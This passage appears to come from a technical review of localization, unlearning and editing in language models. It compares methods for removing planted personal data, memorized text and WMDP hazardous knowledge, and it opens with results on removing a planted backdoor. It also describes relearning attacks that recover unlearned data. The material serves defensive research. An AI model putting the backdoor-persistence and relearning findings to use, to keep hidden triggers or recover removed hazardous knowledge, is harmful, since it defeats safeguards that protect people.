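In the text model, only the trained mask removed the backdoor. Removing the weights with the largest gradients tripled the perplexity and left the backdoor almost intact, so those weights were important for ordinary text. Like He and colleagues' score, the gradient score omits the weight's own value.

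In the text model, the same methods worked well on the other kind of addition, sequences with random errors. That model had memorized only 13% of these, and every removal method cut the share to less than 1.4%. In the number model, measured removal of single neurons also had little effect, lowering the share from 34.7% to 29.3%. The backdoor's near-zero loss may have made the gradients less useful, but it can't explain why measured removal failed too. Redundancy is a more likely reason.

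### Personal data in randomly chosen weights

In July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues applied planting to whole language models and to single weights. They used two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, and invented 1,200 people with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights outside the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, could change all the weights.

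About 5% was the minimum, because with 1% or 2% neither model memorized the data well enough to use. After the planting, the models did about as well on general tests as before.

Three of the groups became the forget set and three became the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues ran existing unlearning methods and compared the weights each method changed with the weights that held the forget set. Their location score is the probability that a random weight from the planted set ranks above a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They ranked weights by several measures, such as the size of the change and whether it reversed the change made in planting, and reported each method's best score.

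The methods work in different ways:

- SimNPO retrains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely.
- AlphaEdit changes the output matrices of selected feed-forward layers.
- MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not?* (2024), looks for regions where the gradient for the unwanted data is large and points in a different direction from the gradient for the data to be kept, and updates only those regions.
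- OracleGrad, which serves as a comparison, knows the planted weights and can change nothing else. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

The table gives the results for email addresses. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Method | Location score: 1B | Location score: 7B | Forgotten tokens still predicted correctly (%): 1B | 7B | Change in MMLU score (points): 7B |
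|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

The other three kinds of personal data gave nearly the same location scores. SimNPO suppressed most of the email addresses while changing planted and other weights almost indiscriminately. In the 7B model it also severely damaged general knowledge, while OracleGrad did not.

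OracleGrad's high location score is expected because it could change only planted weights. Its good results suggest that knowing the location helps, but its training objective also differs from SimNPO's. Running OracleGrad's objective on an equally large random set of weights would separate the two explanations.

Boglioni and colleagues then tested relearning. They trained each model briefly on the details of other invented people, asked about each of the 100 people in the forget set 200 times, and counted how many of the 100 had their data leaked at least once. Models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, those edited with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted relearning as well as OracleGrad did, though its location score was near chance. The 7B model edited with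 MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. So a method does not always need to change the right weights to withstand this attack, which the researchers describe as straightforward.

### What the location scores say about gradients

The location score measures where an unlearning method changes weights. It doesn't test gradient-times-weight scores directly, although MemFlex uses gradients to decide where to edit. The random placement also makes the test unusually hard for MemFlex, because every large matrix contains about the same proportion of planted weights. A method that picks whole matrices will therefore score about 0.5 even if it picks them well. To do better, it would have to distinguish individual weights within a matrix. Boglioni and colleagues checked the scores within the parts that MemFlex and AlphaEdit could edit and found no improvement.

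A direct test would compute first-order estimates on the planted models and calculate the same location score from them. The gap between output scores would be a safer metric than the loss. The loss is near zero, and training on a person's data pushes its derivatives towards zero only in the weights that training is allowed to change. The other weights can keep larger derivatives, so a score based on the loss could favour the wrong weights.

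### Planted and natural storage

A method that finds planted text may still fail on text that a model learned in the ordinary way. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) compared two kinds of memorized text in small models trained on children's stories. For one set of models, the training data repeated 100 of the stories 128 times each. For the other, the repeated stories also had random strings of tokens attached. Removing neurons chosen by integrated gradients erased the random strings with little damage to the model, but worked much less well on the ordinary stories.

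Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a model stores natural text in the same parts that handle language in general, and they prove that training favours this overlap in a simplified linear network. The random strings have less in common with other text, so a model is more likely to store them separately. LACUNA's data falls in between, since a licence number is close to random but a birth city appears in plenty of ordinary text.

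Memorized text may be hard to remove cleanly even when training confines it to known neurons. Ghosal and colleagues let repeated stories change only one set of neurons and all other stories change only another set. Removing the first set still made the model worse on new stories, and the harm grew as training went on, because the second set had adapted to the presence of the first. LACUNA's models could adapt in the same way, since ordinary text kept changing all their weights while they were trained on the personal data. Its masks record where the personal data changed the model, but they may not include every weight the model needs to recall that data.

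The units that produce a memorized item can also vary with the prompt. In image generators, *Finding DoRI* (2025) reported that different inputs could produce the same memorized image through very different patterns of activation, in every type of layer it examined. Scores computed from one prompt can therefore miss units that another prompt would use. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories in any small set of weights, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

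## Unlearning and editing: whether the choice of weights matters

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, while still performing well on the retain set. Many unlearning methods change only selected weights, to avoid disturbing the rest of the model. But SimNPO suppressed most of the invented email addresses while changing weights almost indiscriminately, so it isn't obvious that choosing the right weights helps. *SIMU* (2025) notes that most early work on choosing weights used models like BERT, which fill in missing words, and left models that write text largely untested.

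### Three rules for choosing weights

In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) compute the derivative of the forget-set loss with respect to every weight and select the weights whose derivatives are largest in absolute value, usually the top half. They then train those weights so that the network gives random wrong labels to the forget set and correct labels to everything else.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), from Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, uses the Fisher information, the average squared derivative. It selects a weight if its Fisher information on the forget set, F_f, is more than α times its Fisher information on the whole training set, F. It then multiplies the weight by

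β = min(λ·F/F_f, 1),

where α and λ are settings. With λ = 1, a weight whose Fisher information is 20 times higher on the forget set shrinks to 5% of its value. Foster and colleagues first considered zeroing every weight with any Fisher information on the forget set, but most weights have some, so this would ruin the model. On image classifiers, SSD was competitive with methods that retrain.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score a weight w using two derivatives, g_f for the loss that the unlearning method minimizes on the forget set and g_r for the loss on the retain set:

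w·g_f − g_r·g_f/γ.

Here γ is a rough estimate of the retain loss's curvature. The method ranks weights by the absolute value of this score and trains the highest-ranked ones.

The first term is the first-order estimate of removing the weight, with the sign reversed. The second comes from imagining that training on the retain set readjusts the weight. Jia and colleagues multiply the weight by 1 + μ, allow for the readjustment, and estimate the change in the forget loss as

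μ·(w − g_r/γ)·g_f − μ²·g_r·g_f/γ.

WAGLE treats μ as small, drops the μ² term and divides by μ. But removing a weight means setting μ = −1. The two terms containing γ then cancel, leaving −w·g_f, because readjusting a weight makes no difference if it is then multiplied by zero. WAGLE's score therefore estimates the effect of a small proportional change, and matches the ablation estimate only when its second term is negligible.

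Whether the readjustment g_r/γ is negligible depends on γ, which Jia and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶ for hazardous knowledge and 10⁴ for the Harry Potter books. For a weight of 0.01 with a retain derivative g_r of 10⁻⁵, the hazardous-knowledge setting gives a readjustment of 10, a thousand times the weight itself, so the score is almost entirely a product of two gradients. The Harry Potter setting gives 10⁻⁹, so the score is almost exactly an ablation estimate.

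| Method | Score | What the score estimates | Treatment of the selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Size of the forget gradient | Sensitivity to a small change | Training |
| SSD | F_f/F | Sensitivity on the forget set relative to all data | Shrinking towards zero |
| WAGLE | w·g_f − g_r·g_f/γ | Small proportional change, or ablation if γ is large | Training |

### Small changes and removal

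Suppose a model's score for an unwanted answer is m = a·x₁ + b·x₂, with a = 4 and b = 0, and a prompt sets x₁ and x₂ to 1. Then m = 4, all of it from a. The derivative with respect to each weight is 1, so SalUn's rule ranks the two weights equally. The first-order estimates of the change in m from removing each weight are −4 for a and 0 for b, and both are exact.

Sensitivity is a sensible measure for a method that goes on to train the selected weights. In a gradient step of size η, each weight changes the loss by about −η times its squared derivative, so training the weights with the largest derivatives changes the loss fastest. Training could bring m to zero by moving a from 4 to 0 or by moving b from 0 to −4. A weight with a high sensitivity score can therefore control the answer, but it may store none of it.

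SSD shrinks each selected weight to β times its value, which has, to first order, 1 − β times the effect of removing the weight. But its selection rule, like He and colleagues' score, leaves out the weight's value, so it can select weights that are already near zero.

### Results with and without random controls

To show that the choice of weights matters, a study should compare it with a random choice of the same number of weights, but many published results lack this control. Fan and colleagues had ResNet-18 forget 10% of its training photographs and compared the result with a network retrained without them. Averaged over four measures, SalUn, which selects weights, differed from the retrained network by 1.15 percentage points, compared with 7.15 for random labelling without selection. But as the paper describes them, only SalUn also trains on the remaining photographs, so selection may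 not explain the whole improvement. Fan and colleagues did try random selection on an image generator that had to forget airplanes, where their sample pictures show that it sometimes produced noise or spoiled other kinds of image.

Jia and colleagues compared WAGLE's selection of weights with a random selection on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The model had to forget a tenth of the set, called the forget set. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three training objectives, each applied to all the weights of Llama 2 7B, to a random selection or to WAGLE's selection. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set, NPO treats the forget set's answers as bad examples, and PO trains the model to decline to answer.

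| Objective | Forgetting: all weights | Random | WAGLE | Ability kept: all weights | Random | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 51.6 | 49.5 | 53.5 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| NPO | 95.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 56.2 | 42.3 | 61.9 |
| PO | 72.3 | 71.9 | 74.2 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 89.4 |

WAGLE beat random selection in every comparison, but the margin was wide only for the ability the model kept under NPO. WAGLE works best when it selects between 80% and 95% of the weights. Any two selections of 80% have at least three-quarters of their weights in common, so this experiment mainly tests which few weights to leave alone and provides little evidence about where the model stores facts about the authors.

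WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with four options each, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. Jia and colleagues tested unlearning on Zephyr-7B, with MMLU as the measure of general knowledge. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Weights trained | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
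| None (original model) | 63.9 | 44.0 | 58.2 |
| All, with GradDiff | 33.9 | 34.8 | 44.6 |
| WAGLE's selection, with GradDiff | 32.2 | 30.4 | 55.3 |
| All, with NPO | 33.2 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| WAGLE's selection, with NPO | 30.2 | 29.2 | 50.3 |

Selecting weights preserved 11 to 13 points of general knowledge and slightly improved forgetting. The experiment had no random control, so freezing an arbitrary share of the weights might have helped too. The same is true of the test on copyrighted text, which used passages from the Harry Potter books. Overlap between the model's continuations and the original fell from 0.165 to 0.074 when all the weights were trainable, and to 0.043 with WAGLE.

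### Unlearning when the location is known

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared three selection methods with random choice on TOFU. They scored each feed-forward neuron's outgoing weights as a unit, selected the top 10% of neurons, and trained those weights with NPO.

Stronger forgetting usually reduces general ability more, so comparing two methods at a single point on this trade-off can be misleading. Lee and colleagues therefore mixed the unlearned model with the original in steps of 5% to trace the full curve. The table gives the area under that curve and the quality of forgetting when general ability has fallen to 95% of its original level. Higher is better for both.

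| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B: area | Forgetting at 95% | OLMo 2 7B: area | Forgetting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation size | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection scored best in every column. WAGLE normally scores individual weights, so Lee and colleagues also ran it in that form on Llama, training the top-scoring 80%. WAGLE's area was 0.532 against 0.536 for a random 80%, and its forgetting score was −13.54 against −11.40. In two further variations, WAGLE's area was 0.005 higher than random selection's, but its forgetting score was lower. These results conflict with the advantage over random selection that Jia and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models and compared methods differently, since Jia and colleagues reported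 one point for each method.

The three methods might simply have picked the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues fixed the location themselves:

1. They trained a model on the retain set only, which gave them a perfect example of a model that doesn't know the forget set.
2. They picked 10% of the neurons at random and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights on the forget set.
3. They then unlearned the forget set by changing either those weights or the outgoing weights of a different random 10%.

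The table shows the area under the trade-off curve for four unlearning objectives, averaged over five runs. WGA raises the loss on the forget set, DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know", and RMU scrambles the model's activations on the forget set.

| Objective | Llama: planted neurons | Llama: other neurons | OLMo: planted neurons | OLMo: other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
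| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Across both measures, the planted neurons did better in nine of 16 comparisons and the others in seven. The smallest p-value was 0.31. Five runs can't rule out a small benefit from knowing the location, but no difference in the table exceeds 0.007, while the choice of objective changes the area by up to 0.2.

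These objectives all use the model's outputs or one layer's activations, so they may have been too indirect to benefit from the right location. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the model to match the reference model's feed-forward outputs in every layer. Changing the other neurons reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the planted ones.

### Why training the wrong weights can work

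In the two-weight example, suppose a second prompt asks for the same answer in another format, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The table shows the unwanted answer's score on each prompt:

| Change to the model | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Move a from 4 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move b from 0 to −4 | 0 | 4 |

A test that uses only the first prompt gives both changes a perfect score, although the second leaves the answer in place and only cancels it. There are many ways to cancel an answer in a large model. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on Llama, 10% of the neurons had about 188 million outgoing weights, and the forget set had 400 questions. Almost any selection that large has enough weights to cancel 400 answers. Good unlearning scores therefore show that the chosen weights are sufficient to control the output, but not that the knowledge was stored in them.

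Setting weights to zero is a stricter test than training them, because training can make them cancel something stored in other weights. Orgad and colleagues tried zeroing weights to remove factual knowledge, but could not separate trivia from other abilities.

Relearning is another way to distinguish cancelled knowledge from removed knowledge. Lee and colleagues measured their models immediately after unlearning, so their result doesn't rule out a more lasting benefit from choosing the right location. Boglioni and colleagues found such a benefit for email addresses.

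### Editing facts outside the traced layers

Model editing replaces a fact instead of removing it, and researchers have often taken a successful edit as confirmation of where the fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that inference on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, GPT-J assigned a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle" as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability returned. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

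They also edited each fact in nine different layers using ROME, which rewrites one feed-forward matrix. If tracing finds the place to edit, edits should work best in layers where tracing shows a large effect. In layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

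ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure presumably comes from that one layer, and there was little left for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' further tests are more convincing. They tried four editing methods on five problems, which included erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

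They hypothesize that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because layers add information to the residual stream one after another. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing may still correctly show where the model carries a fact, but it doesn't identify the best place to edit, and a successful edit doesn't confirm the trace. The experiment studied whole layers and measured the effects of patches, so it provides no direct evidence about gradient scores for single weights.

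### Targeting the step that looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that the result depends on how researchers choose where to edit. Earlier work had found that when a model is asked for an athlete's sport, certain feed-forward layers look up the sport and add it to the residual stream, and later parts of the model extract it and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that methods based on the final output, such as causal tracing and attribution patching, tend to select the extraction step. Changing that step can stop the model from answering one form of question while leaving the fact available for others.

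They found the lookup layers by training simple classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the activations, then choosing the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They fine-tuned only those layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters selected by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random, and fine-tuned whole models.

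Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions, a format absent from the training. Models with these edits gave the new answer over 40% more often than models edited by any other method. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%. Classifiers could still identify almost every original sport from the early layers of the causal-tracing models.

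The advantage did not appear in every task. When the researchers changed every player of one sport to golf, most selections did about equally well, and only the task with individual athletes gave an informative relearning test. The researchers also identified the lookup layers by studying the model's intermediate steps by hand. Attribution patching, the gradient method in the comparison, was one of the output-based methods that often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. These results support choosing layers carefully, though not by gradient, when an edit must still work on new questions and after retraining.

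### Circuits chosen by integrated gradients

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, use gradients to choose weights, with a method called MANSU. They score every connection between parts of the model by averaging gradients along a path between the activations on altered and ordinary prompts. They then add up the scores of the connections into each feed-forward layer and select the top ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers.

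MANSU trains those layers to forget, but leaves unchanged the weights with the highest Fisher information on the retain set. Quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 values to save memory, and most changes from ordinary unlearning are so small that this rounding erases them. MANSU therefore enlarges every small change until it is big enough to remain after rounding.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP, each time with the same model's MMLU score:

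| Method | Biology | MMLU | Chemistry | MMLU | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | 60.3 | 53.3 | 60.3 | 47.7 | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 26.0 | 23.5 | 49.3 | 55.0 | 35.7 | 54.3 |
| NPO, all weights | 44.3 | 56.3 | 25.3 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 57.3 | 33.3 | 58.4 | 32.3 | 58.6 |

MANSU kept the most general knowledge in all three subjects, but its forgetting stood out less. Sadhu and colleagues write that NPO forgot only half as much biology as MANSU, but their results put the two methods 1.3 points apart, and NPO forgot more chemistry. MANSU differed more clearly from gradient ascent in its response to quantization, which raised gradient ascent's biology accuracy from 26.0% to 31.0% and lowered MANSU's from 43.0% to 39.0%.

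For biology, Sadhu and colleagues also ran MANSU on a random circuit of the same size as the selected one. With the random circuit, accuracy was 50.0% on the hazardous questions and 47.0% on MMLU, compared with 43.0% and 57.3% with the selected circuit. The lowest-scoring circuit did worse than both, at 55.1% and 45.1%. They present these results as a rebuttal of earlier doubts about localization.

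This experiment is the best evidence here that a gradient-based choice can help on hazardous knowledge, but it compares the selected circuit with only one random circuit. Choosing the wrong layers also isn't the only way to lose general knowledge, since MMLU fell to 44.9% with the right layers when weights with high Fisher information weren't protected. Sadhu and colleagues recomputed the circuit's attribution scores after unlearning and found that they had changed more for the selected circuit than for the random one. That comparison is partly circular, because in one case they had trained the layers whose scores they were checking. Ten feed-forward layers contain about 22% of the model's weights, although the paper counts only about 3.2% of all weights as effectively changed. The experiment therefore supports choosing some layers over others, but it doesn't identify particular weights that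 hold hazardous knowledge.

### Confining knowledge during training

A developer who decides in advance where a model will store something doesn't have to search for it later. Cloud and colleagues proposed this in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which controls the weights that each kind of training data can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every block for the unwanted subject and treats the training data in three ways:

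- Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe runs through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, SGTM sets the reserved weights to zero. This is a true ablation, and it doesn't need a gradient estimate to choose the weights. Running safe text without the reserved weights also addresses a problem Ghosal and colleagues found, where the rest of a model adapts to the presence of the weights set aside.

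SGTM's main attraction is that it still works when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each block for Spanish. When they left some of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed the language better than filtering out the labelled Spanish before training, though the SGTM model had a higher loss on English. Training on unlabelled Spanish still mostly changed the reserved weights. Less of it leaked into the other weights in larger models, over a range of 8 to 64 million parameters.

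They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same performance on other subjects, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either of two kinds of filtering did. One removed only biology articles, and the stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM needed about 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general knowledge.

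SGTM differed most clearly from unlearning after training in how much text the model needed to relearn biology. A model unlearned with RMU returned to the original level after 13 million tokens of biology text. The SGTM model and the model trained with strict filtering each needed 92 million, and the model trained with the weaker filter needed 85 million. By this measure, zeroing the reserved weights was about as effective as never training on the biology articles. The method can't help with a subject that wasn't chosen for confinement before training. Shilov and colleagues' largest model is also about one-thirtieth the size of the chat models in the other experiments.
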